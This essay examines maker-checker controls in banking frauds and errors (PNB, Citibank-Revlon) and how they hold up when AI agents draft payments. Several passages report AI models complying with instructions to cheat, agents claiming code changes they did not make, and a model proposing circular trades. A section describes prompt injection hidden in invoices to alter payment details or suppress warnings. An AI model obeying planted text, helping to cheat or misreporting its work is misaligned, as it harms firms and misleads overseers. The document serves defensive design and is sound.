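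The results are only suggestive about human checkers. Naming a lead would have helped at UBS if it had made one person responsible for following up the desk's breaks. But a person may also stay silent out of ambition or fear, which being named lead would not change. A lead in a finance department would also need different powers from one who can change any file, because that lead would be both maker and checker of each correction. The finance lead should be able to stop a payment and demand evidence, but not rewrite the payment.

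Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a closer parallel in a consulting task, where an ethics lead had authority over the team but was outside its normal chain of delegation. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams with such a lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

Ownership may be even less clear when a person and an AI prepare something together. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source changes prepared jointly by a person and an AI had no outside review or comment. Changes from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Open-source projects have looser rules than banks, but an unfamiliar maker should normally get more scrutiny.

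### Blame without power

A checker may be clearly responsible on paper but have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident in an automated system, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose clogging started the accident.

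A person who approves an agent's payments could end up in the same position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an agent that services loans, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the agent wrongly freezes customers' accounts, the reviewer's name will be in the log. The book argues that the organisation should answer for the harm, and that the approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

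Reviewers without a real choice may also feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them with six, four, two or one possible action, though they could always reject everything. After a crash, people with only one action felt less responsible than the others. Two options were enough to prevent this, and more made no significant difference. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

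The participants were volunteers in a simulation, so the study does not show how professional checkers would feel. But many payment screens offer a similar choice. If rejecting a draft only leaves an unpaid invoice that nobody else will handle, "approve" is the only useful option. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not count as human oversight.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, worry about the opposite danger. If everyone can blame the AI, an organisation may develop an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears. They advise public agencies to keep clear lines of human accountability and ensure that people who work with AI can verify that it works correctly. On this view, the organisation should give the checker real control instead of shielding the checker from blame.

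In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) separate answering for harm from being blamed for it. They argue that whoever sets an agent's goals and limits must explain and justify them when something goes wrong, even if that person was not at fault. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they have a good justification or excuse. With a payments agent, the manager who set its limits and the reviewers' workload would often have to answer for the harm before the person who clicked "approve".

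Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and Elish accepts that not every automated system creates a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. At UBS, too, the regulators held the bank responsible for its weak controls and did not single out the junior controller. The bank did discipline employees involved, withholding or reclaiming more than £34 million in pay.

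The two concerns are compatible. A firm can hold checkers responsible for careless approvals if they had the time, evidence and standing to refuse. Their pay and promotion should not depend on how many drafts they clear, and someone outside the team that benefits from the payments should handle disputed refusals. If a firm cannot meet these conditions, it should not count the approval as a control.

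## Collusion between maker and checker: Punjab National Bank, 2018

At Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large Indian state-controlled bank, staff responsible for the control allegedly took part in the fraud, whereas the checkers at UBS believed a trader they should have challenged. Prosecutors say officials at one Mumbai branch of PNB guaranteed more than $1 billion of foreign loans to companies belonging to the jeweller Nirav Modi and kept the guarantees out of the bank's ledger. PNB reported the matter in January 2018. The main trial had not finished by October 2026, so much of this account remains allegation.

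### A guarantee with no ledger entry

*The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), Westminster Magistrates' Court's judgment on India's request to extradite Modi from Britain, quotes statements by PNB staff explaining how the guarantees should have worked. An Indian importer could often borrow more cheaply abroad than at home, but the foreign lender wanted a guarantee. PNB guaranteed the loan with a letter of undertaking, a commitment to repay it if the importer did not.

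The importer applied with invoices and shipping documents. The branch head could approve the letter if the importer had a large enough credit limit. Otherwise the importer had to deposit 110% of the amount in cash. The foreign exchange department then sent the letter over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other instructions. At the same time, the department recorded the letter in the core banking system, PNB's main ledger, and charged a commission.

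SWIFT and the ledger were not connected, so staff could send a letter without recording it. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative agency, alleges that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager in the foreign exchange department, and Manoj Kharat, a "single window operator", did this. The Special CBI Court, Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025) describes the CBI's allegation that they issued eight letters worth $44 million on three days in February 2017, without the required applications, approvals or ledger entries. Investigators eventually counted 1,214 unrecorded letters for Modi's companies between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.7 billion.

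PNB lost less than the full $3.7 billion because the companies allegedly used new loans to repay old ones. When the scheme stopped, 150 letters worth about $1 billion were outstanding. The CBI makes similar allegations about the companies of Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi, which received 142 unauthorised letters in 2017, according to The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* (2018).

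### Were there two people?

The CBI accuses Shetty and Kharat of issuing the letters together. Their ranks suggest that Kharat prepared the messages and Shetty authorised them, but the Mumbai order does not specify who did what. The branch head should also have approved each letter. Modi's lawyers told the British court that branch heads had done so, and some of those branch heads were still under investigation when the court ruled.

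One person may sometimes have controlled both steps. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without authority. He reportedly shared it with several people, including directors of Modi's companies. If so, a borrower could have sent the guarantee for its own loan. But this is a press account of what a suspect said under questioning in the first weeks of the case. Neither the Mumbai order nor the British court's findings on the fraud rely on it.

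### Why it lasted for years

PNB used the ledger to monitor how much it had guaranteed, so nobody monitored letters that were missing from it. The foreign banks had no reason to complain while the loans were being repaid. Shetty also allegedly gave some letters terms of more than 350 days, which delayed the date when repayment was due.

The paperwork was missing too. An employee of Modi's group said he delivered the application documents to Shetty and, on his supervisor's instructions, collected the bank's original set a few days later. The auditors who checked the branch's transactions throughout the year reported nothing wrong. The CBI has since charged a former PNB internal auditor with conspiring in the Choksi case, as Charul Shah Joshi reports in *CBI Chargesheets Former Auditor, 3 Gitanjali Gems Executives*.

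PNB had records that did not depend on what Shetty entered in the ledger. SWIFT held the messages. According to the CBI, the foreign banks paid the loans into PNB's own accounts abroad, so the money should have appeared on the statements for those accounts. PNB also collected only 78 million rupees ($1.2 million) in commission on the 150 letters, when it should have charged about 2.37 billion ($37 million). As at Barings and Société Générale, someone comparing cash movements with the books might have found the problem without asking the people involved.

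India's central bank had asked for such a comparison. The Reserve Bank of India (2018) says it had warned banks at least three times since August 2016 that staff could misuse SWIFT. One warning followed a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised banks to consider connecting SWIFT to their ledgers and requiring a third authorisation for large transactions. A central bank official later told investigators that PNB should also have reconciled the two systems every day.

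Senior PNB staff met within a week of the first warning and discussed connecting the systems. The IT department decided to wait for an upgrade of the ledger software, and the chief executive approved the delay. That autumn the central bank sent PNB an urgent questionnaire. PNB replied that nobody could send a financial SWIFT message without a ledger entry and that branches were reconciling the two. The Mumbai court called this reply misleading. The CBI has charged the general manager who sent it.

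PNB issued all 150 outstanding letters between February and May 2017, after these warnings. Connecting the systems in 2016 would have prevented those letters, but not necessarily the loss. Since Modi's companies were repaying old loans with new ones, stopping earlier would have left PNB owing whatever was outstanding at the time.

Of the central bank's two main suggestions, a daily comparison of SWIFT messages with the ledger resists collusion better than a third approver from the same branch. With a third approver, a fraudster has to recruit or deceive one more person, but a comparison run from outside the branch works even if everyone in the branch is dishonest.

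### A retirement and a request for cash

Shetty retired on 31 May 2017. Supriya Sakhare, a colleague in the foreign exchange department, took over some of the import work. She told investigators that her manager, whom the CBI also accuses, had her issue six letters for Modi's companies that autumn. In December he told her that Modi's side wanted the letters to continue without ledger entries, as they had under Shetty. This made her worry about her own six letters, which software problems had kept her from entering. She managed to record them on 11 January 2018.

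Five days later, the companies asked for new letters worth about $51 million. Dinesh Bhardwaj, an assistant general manager, said they must first deposit the full amount in cash. He then learned that eight older letters, due for payment on 25 January, were not in the ledger. The companies warned that without new credit they would default on the old loans. PNB complained to the CBI on 29 January, and by mid-February it had found all 150 letters.

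Shetty's retirement seems to have mattered because his work passed to people who had no stake in hiding the old letters. Many banks deliberately arrange a similar handover by requiring staff in sensitive jobs to take at least two weeks' leave in a row. A fraud that needs daily attention may then come to light while its organiser is away.

### What the courts have decided

Modi's lawyers told the British court that nobody had deceived PNB. They said the letters were part of an ordinary credit facility that the bank had known about for years, and that the dispute began when PNB abruptly withdrew it. The judge found this implausible because the letters were missing from the ledger and the companies could not produce any document approving such a facility. But he had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a possible conviction, not whether Modi was guilty.

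In March 2026 the High Court in London refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal (Three Raymond Buildings, *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused*, 2026). The New Indian Express reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that he had also lost at the European Court of Human Rights (*Nirav Modi loses final legal challenge in Europe*, 2026). Later that month, India's foreign ministry still said he would be extradited once proceedings in Britain ended (*Nirav Modi Extradition After UK Legal Proceedings End*, 2026).

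Shetty spent almost six years in custody awaiting trial before the Bombay High Court granted him bail in February 2024, according to Verdictum's *Bombay HC Grants Bail To Gokulnath Raghu Shetty*. He has admitted to investigators that he issued letters for Modi from 2010 but denies gaining from them, according to a 2019 report published by the International Chamber of Commerce. The CBI alleges that he and his wife had 26.3 million rupees (roughly $400,000) of assets they could not explain, according to NDTV. Even if all of it came from bribes, it would be about 0.02% of the whole fraud, which NDTV puts at 130 billion rupees, so a control that depends on two modestly paid employees can cost very little to defeat.

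In September 2025 the Mumbai court discharged K.V. Brahmaji Rao, a former executive director of PNB. It found no evidence that he had joined a conspiracy and held that negligence alone would not make him a criminal. The judge described Shetty and Kharat as the people who committed the fraud, but he was ruling only on Rao's application, so his remarks are not a verdict on them. The case was continuing in October 2026, when the court refused bail to Sandeep Mistry, an associate of Modi's whom Dubai had extradited, as Joshi reports in *Special Court Rejects Bail For Nirav Modi's Close Associate Sandeep Mistry*. The judge thought Mistry might not attend the trial.

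The control failed regardless of the eventual verdicts. In *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India blamed "delinquent behaviour by one or more employees" and failed internal controls. The regulator made that judgment two weeks after the first complaint and did not address who was guilty.

### The assistant at Société Générale

It can be hard to tell an accomplice from someone following instructions. Jérôme Kerviel's trading assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's fictitious trades and passed his explanations on to control staff. Société Générale's inspectors called this an indication of collusion and said the courts would have to confirm it.

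French investigating judges placed the assistant under formal investigation in 2008 but dropped the case in 2009 and sent only Kerviel to trial.

An assistant who enters whatever a trader asks for can help commit fraud without knowing it. The trades looked the same in the bank's records whether or not the assistant knew. His job was the most like an AI agent's of anyone's in these cases, because he turned someone else's instructions into entries.

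### Does a second person reduce corruption?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2024* report, the median loss was $75,000 when one person acted alone, $135,000 with two people, and $329,000 with three or more.

These figures fit the idea that accomplices can defeat controls that would stop one person. But they come from 1,921 cases that examiners chose to report, and the survey asked each examiner about the largest recent case they had investigated, so it leaves out undetected frauds and many small ones. Larger schemes may also need more people, and the accomplices in these cases were not necessarily a maker and a checker.

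*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the effect of a second person more directly, using a bribery game in which either one person or two people together made the official's decisions. Corruption was more common when two people decided together.

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) suggests why. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number, and then a second player did the same. Both earned money only if their reports matched, and higher matching numbers paid more. Pairs reported matches several times as often as honest players would have. They lied less when the two players no longer gained equally from a match.

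The sums in these games were small and nobody risked prison, so the results do not show that maker-checker control increases fraud at banks. Both players in the dice game also profited from the same lie, an arrangement that a well-designed control tries to prevent. Although the experiments are a weak reason to remove the checker, they are a good reason to keep the checker's pay separate from the maker's results.

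The protection from having a maker and a checker depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose one employee in 100 would take part in a fraud, a rate invented for illustration. If a firm pairs makers and checkers at random, both will be willing in one pair in 10,000. If dishonesty spreads between colleagues, Swain and Guttmann's formula for moderate dependence raises that to about 15 pairs in 10,000, although the formula was designed for mistakes, not bribery. If an AI agent drafts whatever it is told to and the person instructing it can also approve the draft, the fraud needs only one willing employee, and the figure rises to one in 100.

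### Telling the agent to cheat

A dishonest manager who wants a false entry usually has to persuade a colleague to make it, and the colleague may refuse, ask for a share or report the request. If an AI agent drafts the entries, the manager only has to type an instruction.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate a task to a machine. In the main task, participants could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with only 12% to 16% of those who delegated the reporting by setting the machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

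This is probably because a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. An instruction like "Make sure this supplier gets paid by Friday" could have the same effect in a finance department. The manager who gives it has not told anyone to split the payment or invent a delivery record, and can say so later.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, then gave the instructions to human agents and language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied less than half the time, while the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually complied. Adding an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating to the user's instructions worked best, though it did not stop every model. General appeals to ethics were less effective.

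Those models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but a firm cannot assume that a current model will. In the CoffeeBench simulation, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them.

Refusal also helps only if the agent can detect that the instruction is dishonest. In the dice task, the model had the true number. If a manager tells a payments agent that 40 pumps arrived when none did, the agent may have only the manager's documents to check, and even a well-behaved agent would then draft the payment. A human clerk might have walked past the empty loading bay or heard that the supplier does not exist.

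The agent makes this kind of fraud easier to investigate in one respect. A manager can pressure a clerk in person and leave no record, but an instruction to an agent is text that the firm can save. The firm should keep it with the draft, where the manager cannot edit it, and show it to the checker. A payment that began with "get this through without a second approval" deserves a closer look even if the invoice is perfect. A careful fraudster would avoid such wording, so the firm still needs an independent delivery record.

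### Steering the agent from outside

Modi's companies allegedly needed help from inside the bank. An outsider who can influence an AI maker may not need an insider at all.

The usual method is prompt injection, planting text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Invoices are an obvious place for it, because a firm has to accept documents from strangers and the agent has to read them. The text might be invisible to a person. An attacker could use it to try to make the agent change a payment detail, treat a new supplier as an established one or leave out a warning.

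Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text with no firm boundary between them. The Centre therefore advised designers to limit the damage a successful injection can do.

In accounts payable, this is another reason to stop the agent from editing the supplier file or approving payments. The payment system should also take the bank account from the supplier file, not from the agent's draft, and block the payment if the invoice shows a different account. Ordinary software can compare the two accounts without interpreting the rest of the invoice.

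A human checker still reviews the payment and is not vulnerable to hidden text in the same way as the agent. But if the checker relies on the agent's summary, the planted text may mislead the checker too, by influencing the summary. The effect resembles collusion, since both approvals support the outsider's payment. However, neither the agent nor the checker has agreed to anything, so looking for bribes or suspicious friendships would not reveal the attack.

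A second AI agent would be a weak defence if it read the same document, because text that steers one model may steer another. It would be more effective if it used different evidence. For example, an agent that sees only the supplier's payment history could flag an unusual account without reading the invoice.

### When the checker gives the instructions

A manager can get around separation of duties most simply by asking an agent to draft a payment and then approving it, without a dishonest colleague or a clever attack. A rule like GitHub's, against approving a change you requested, would stop this. But in finance a manager can also influence a draft less directly, by writing the agent's standing instructions, choosing which documents it receives, or asking a subordinate to make the request. Clark and Wilson barred people from running transaction programs they had written. An agent's standing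 instructions serve much the same purpose as such programs, so whoever writes them should not approve the payments that result.

This requires the payment system to record who requested each payment, who last changed the agent's instructions, who supplied the documents and who approved the draft. Software can then reject an approver who also had one of the other roles. In a small firm, the same few people may do all of these jobs, so an outside accountant or the owner would have to review the payments instead.

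Clark and Wilson's idea of assigning people at random still works for the checker when the maker is an AI agent. If the manager cannot choose who approves the draft, they have to recruit several colleagues or hope for a careless one.

### Losing the motives and the deterrents

Human makers often join a fraud because they have debts, are offered a bribe, want to protect a friend's job or hope that a grateful customer will hire them. Replacing the maker with an AI agent removes these motives. Training may give an agent other reasons to produce a false entry, as the tests on reward-seeking models suggest, but an outsider cannot exploit those simply by offering money.

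Replacing a clerk with an AI agent also removes deterrents to collusion. The prospect of prison or dismissal discourages a clerk but has no comparable effect on an agent. Human accomplices can also fall out over money, boast to the wrong person or testify for a lighter sentence. At PNB, by her own account, Sakhare became worried about unrecorded letters after hearing what her manager had been asked to do. Developers can train an agent to report such a request, but a firm should test whether it does and make sure the report goes to someone other than the manager who made the request.

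An agent also does not take leave or retire, so it can go on applying a manager's dishonest standing instruction while the manager is away. Compulsory leave may then no longer interrupt the fraud. A firm could recover some of the benefit of compulsory leave by having another employee run the agent on a sample of past invoices, using newly written instructions and the original source documents. Large differences between the new drafts and the earlier ones would need an explanation. The people who instruct the agent and approve its drafts should still take leave, and their replacements should be able to see and change the agent's instructions during that time.

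## Three approvals of the same mistake: Citibank and Revlon, 2020

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the American cosmetics company. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, which paid off Revlon's loan three years early. Three people had approved the payment. Unlike the staff accused at Punjab National Bank, they had nothing to gain or hide, but they had all misunderstood the same software.

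Most of the detail comes from *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), the opinion in which Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York decided whether the lenders could keep the money. The opinion also explains how Citibank came to send the money.

### One field out of three

As the loan's administrative agent, Citibank took payments from Revlon and passed them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for new debt, and all the lenders were to receive the interest due so far. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily remove a few lenders from a loan. The workaround was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everyone, then set the loan up again for the lenders who remained.

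To pay out the interest but keep the principal in the bank, staff had to direct the principal to a "wash" account, an internal Citibank account. According to Citibank's instructions, this worked only if staff set three fields to the wash account: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The maker set only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, with a maker, a checker and a final approver. The maker and checker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. The checker reviewed the entry and e-mailed the approver, "Principal set to Wash and Interest Notice released to Investors." The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

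When the checker went to complete the transaction, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and a prompt to confirm, but no amount. The checker expected $7.8 million of interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed normal, and the checker clicked yes.

A routine reconciliation the next morning found the $894 million error. Even then, the approver at first thought that Flexcube had malfunctioned.

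Some lenders returned about $400 million, and Citibank sued for the other $500 million. In February 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep it, because they had received exactly what Revlon owed them and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect a bank like Citibank of such a mistake. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, because the loan was not yet due and there were enough warning signs that a prudent lender would have called Citibank (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*).

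### What the second and third approvals added

If the maker had mistyped the interest, the checker and approver would have had a fair chance of noticing by comparing the figure with the interest notice. They had no such chance with the wash account. The checker saw that the PRINCIPAL field was set and correctly reported this to the approver by e-mail, but the money did not go to the wash account.

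The dependence between maker and checker therefore varies with the kind of error. At Citibank it may have been low for typing errors, but it was close to complete for this one, because the error came from a rule that all three people believed. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have made no difference. A bank that tested its team by planting wrong amounts could get an excellent score without learning anything about this weakness.

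Stopping the checker from e-mailing the approver would not have helped much either, since the approver already held the same belief. The team needed to check the payment against an independent source, such as the manual or the interest notices. The notices stated how much the lenders should expect, and the outgoing payments came to more than 100 times that. The simplest remedy was to put the amount in the warning. The approver could then have seen that $900 million was wrong for a $7.8 million payment without understanding Flexcube's fields.

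### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second employee missed the error, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which summarises a Financial Times report of February 2025. Quartz reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error an hour and a half after the bank had processed the payment. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later and told regulators about the near miss. It said there had been "no impact to the bank or our client" (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

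The first two employees probably did not take in the $81 trillion figure, perhaps because each counted on the other. A shared misunderstanding is unlikely, since no one believes that a customer is due that much. The third employee caught the error by looking at balances instead of the entry, which is also how the reconciliation caught the Revlon error. Citigroup was also luckier this time, because no funds left the bank, whereas Revlon's lenders had already received their money.

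### Reading the agent's description first

An AI agent preparing the Revlon payment could also have written the checker's e-mail. A reviewer who read "principal set to wash account" before opening the entry would look for the PRINCIPAL field, find it set, and approve the payment.

Software developers face this situation whenever an agent proposes a code change and describes it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automated score to compare 23,247 descriptions with the code changes and found a bad mismatch in 1.7%. The true share may be higher, because the score is meant to detect only gross mismatches and missed nearly half of those that people had identified in a test sample. When the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming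 changes that the agent had not made.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the changes that badly mismatched their descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This gap is only limited evidence that reviewers usually notice a mismatch, because more than half of the mismatches came from one tool, GitHub Copilot, and reviewers rejected nearly all of those. For the other four agents combined, the study's figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without. Some of the accepted mismatches were presumably good changes with poor descriptions, so approving them was not always a mistake. Still, for most of these agents, a misleading description reduced the chance of approval only modestly.

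*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people review work that appears correct. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way that did not show. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it, much as Citibank's approver at first blamed the software.

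*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one possible remedy, a screen that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions made by an agent operating a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. One reason may be that people can read an assumption without recognising it as one, as everyone did when the Revlon e-mails stated the fatal assumption twice.

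A reviewer could instead write down the expected result before reading the agent's account of the transaction. For Revlon, that would be "$7.8 million leaves the bank". The reviewer would then compare this with the total the payment system calculates, and read the agent's note last. These studies did not test this order, but it takes little effort and at least gives the reviewer an expectation that did not come from the agent.

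### Asking another model to check

A busy reviewer may prefer to paste the draft into a second AI model and ask whether it looks right. If the reviewer also pastes the agent's note, the note may mislead the second model in the same way it would mislead a person.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models checked identical pieces of code for security flaws when only the surrounding text varied. Between reassuring and alarming versions of that text, results shifted by an average of 23.5% when it reported an earlier verdict of safe or vulnerable, and by 33.2% when the wording of the task changed, for example from "verify this code meets security standards" to "identify security threats". With the alarming wording, the models flagged more code as vulnerable but were no better at telling flawed code from safe code, because false alarms rose about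 as much as correct detections. A reviewer who asks a model to "confirm that this payment is correct" is therefore likely to get fewer objections than one who asks what is wrong with it, whether or not the payment is correct.

Leaving out the note removes one source of dependence between the two models, but they may still share the same misunderstandings, as the three people at Citibank did.

### The first measurements of shared errors

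*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. On the smaller leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong options. On the larger one, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

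Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The researchers also let models grade each other without an answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. So a firm that uses one model to estimate another's error rate will tend to get a figure that is too low.

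Agreement is hard to interpret when models are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

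If the two models actually agree 91% of the time, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues found that AI graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. They also found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike.

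### Tests on newer models

Those models are now obsolete, but tests from 2026 show the same problem in much stronger ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several groups of models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of responses. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were small. The fourth column gives the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as each group.

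| Group of judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

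The first row is like the Revlon approval. Three excellent judges from three companies provided little more information than one, and their majority vote was barely more accurate than a typical judge. If two models are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The 60% figure is slightly above the level that Swain and Guttmann called high dependence.

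The true figure may be somewhat lower. If a reference answer is wrong, good models will tend to be marked wrong together for answering correctly, and this matters more when they make so few errors. The task also involves judging quality, which is less clear-cut than matching an invoice.

Tests on other tasks found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language models the items on which a cheaper kind of AI grader had made its most confident errors. The language models repeated the error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from their usual habits. Confidence in the first model's answer is therefore a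 poor reason to skip an outside check.

A narrower question may get a more reliable answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a long report or an agent's record of its work met one specific requirement, excluding requirements that were subjective or could not be checked from the text. The best models did about as well as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, compared with a human average of 94.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding records, compared with 90.5%. A second model is therefore probably more useful for checking whether a contract contains a payment date than for judging whether a payment looks reasonable. But even two accurate models can make the same mistakes, and these scores don't measure how often that happens.

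### When a second model helps

Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as those of the three Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that adding an auditor from another model family did not make a system's errors less like the original model's, while using a smaller model from the same family did. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and found that similarity in the meaning of their answers poorly predicted whether they would fail together. A measure based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their raw text predicted this better. By that measure, shared failures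 were about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar. But the relationship was loose, so a firm should use such a measure only to shortlist candidate models.

A weaker model often makes different errors, but it also makes more of them. Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 judgements and gets 80 wrong. By Hossain and colleagues' averages, a second leading model would flag about 32 of the errors and about 32 correct judgements. A typical open-weight model from the test would flag about 44 of the errors, but also about 300 correct judgements. Few payments teams could investigate that many false alarms carefully.

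*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of a second reviewer. It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. A lightweight Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

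Song's records for the Claude reviews are incomplete, and one set was doubtful enough to exclude, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors. In an earlier pilot, Song used one model as worker, verifier and director. When the later stages had access to the earlier conclusions, they only confirmed them. Citibank's six-eye review also had three stages, and its later reviewers, who could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them too.

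It may help to have the second model produce its own answer in a different form before anyone compares the two. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with models that turned programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the rate fell only slightly on the first set, to 21.9%, and to 5.7% on the second. For a loan payment, the second model could work out from the loan agreement how much each lender should receive, without seeing the draft.

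Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote discarded the right answer whenever too few models gave it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends using three or four models from different families and treating a split verdict as a signal to look further. It also warns that a unanimous panel can still be confidently wrong when the models share a misconception. In a payments team, a split verdict should send the draft to a person with the source documents. The team should still call a supplier about a new bank account even when the models all agree.

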